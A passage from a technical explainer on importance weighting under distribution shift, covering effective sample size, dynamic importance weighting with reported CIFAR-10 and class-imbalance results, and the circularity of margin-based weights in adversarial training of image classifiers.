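where χ² is the average of (q/p − 1)² over the source distribution p, and q is the target. If the weights equal q/p, then n/(χ² + 1) is the effective sample size for large n. In a large dataset with equal numbers of the three kinds of image, this term would be about 32% larger than with no mismatch, the same as losing just over 40% of the data.

That factor depends on the true ratio, not on the training weights, so a defender facing a selective attacker can't avoid it by training without weights. But if the attacker picks images uniformly, as in standard AutoAttack evaluations, uneven weights increase the variance without correcting anything.

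### Circular estimates

So far the correct weights have been known. Estimating them for images creates what Fang and colleagues call a circular dependency, because good weights require features from a trained classifier, and training that classifier requires the weights.

An obvious shortcut is to train a classifier without weights, take its features and estimate the weights once. These features are biased towards the source data, and so are the resulting weights. Fang and colleagues' method, dynamic importance weighting, updates both together. It needs a small validation set from the target distribution, and the version they recommend handles each batch as follows:

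1. Compute the current network's loss on a batch of training examples and a batch of validation examples.
2. Choose training weights that make the two sets of losses match as closely as possible, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy. The weights must be non-negative, stay below a fixed limit and average about 1.
3. Hold the weights fixed and update the network on the weighted training loss.

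Suppose 80% of the training losses are 0.2 and 20% are 2, while the validation losses are split evenly between the two values. Weighting the training losses of 0.2 by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and those of 2 by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 makes the two distributions match. The weights need not equal the true ratio q/p for every example, since they only have to make the current network's loss distributions match.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels corrupted and 1,000 clean validation images, matching raw inputs gave 44.3% accuracy. Estimating the weights once from a pretrained network's losses gave 76.4%, and updating them throughout training gave 80.4%. The method gave mislabelled images very low weights. A weight of zero removes an image from training, which changes the final solution even for a network that can fit every training example. The theorems above don't cover this case because they require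 positive weights.

When only the class frequencies changed, the gains were much smaller. On images of clothing with a 100:1 imbalance between classes, accuracy was 83.5% without weights, 83.3% with the true weights and 84.0% with dynamic weighting. At 200:1, accuracy was 79.1%, 80.2% and 81.4%. The standard deviations were 1 to 2 points, so even the true weights made little measurable difference, in line with Byrd and Lipton's results.

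The margin weights in adversarial training are circular too, because the margins determine the weights and the weighted training changes the margins. Fang and colleagues check each new set of weights against real target data, but Zeng and colleagues, GAIRAT and MAIL have no such data, so repeating the cycle can't correct a wrong guess about the attacker. A sample of real attacks would help, but it would soon be out of date if attackers chose those examples for their effect on an earlier version of the model.
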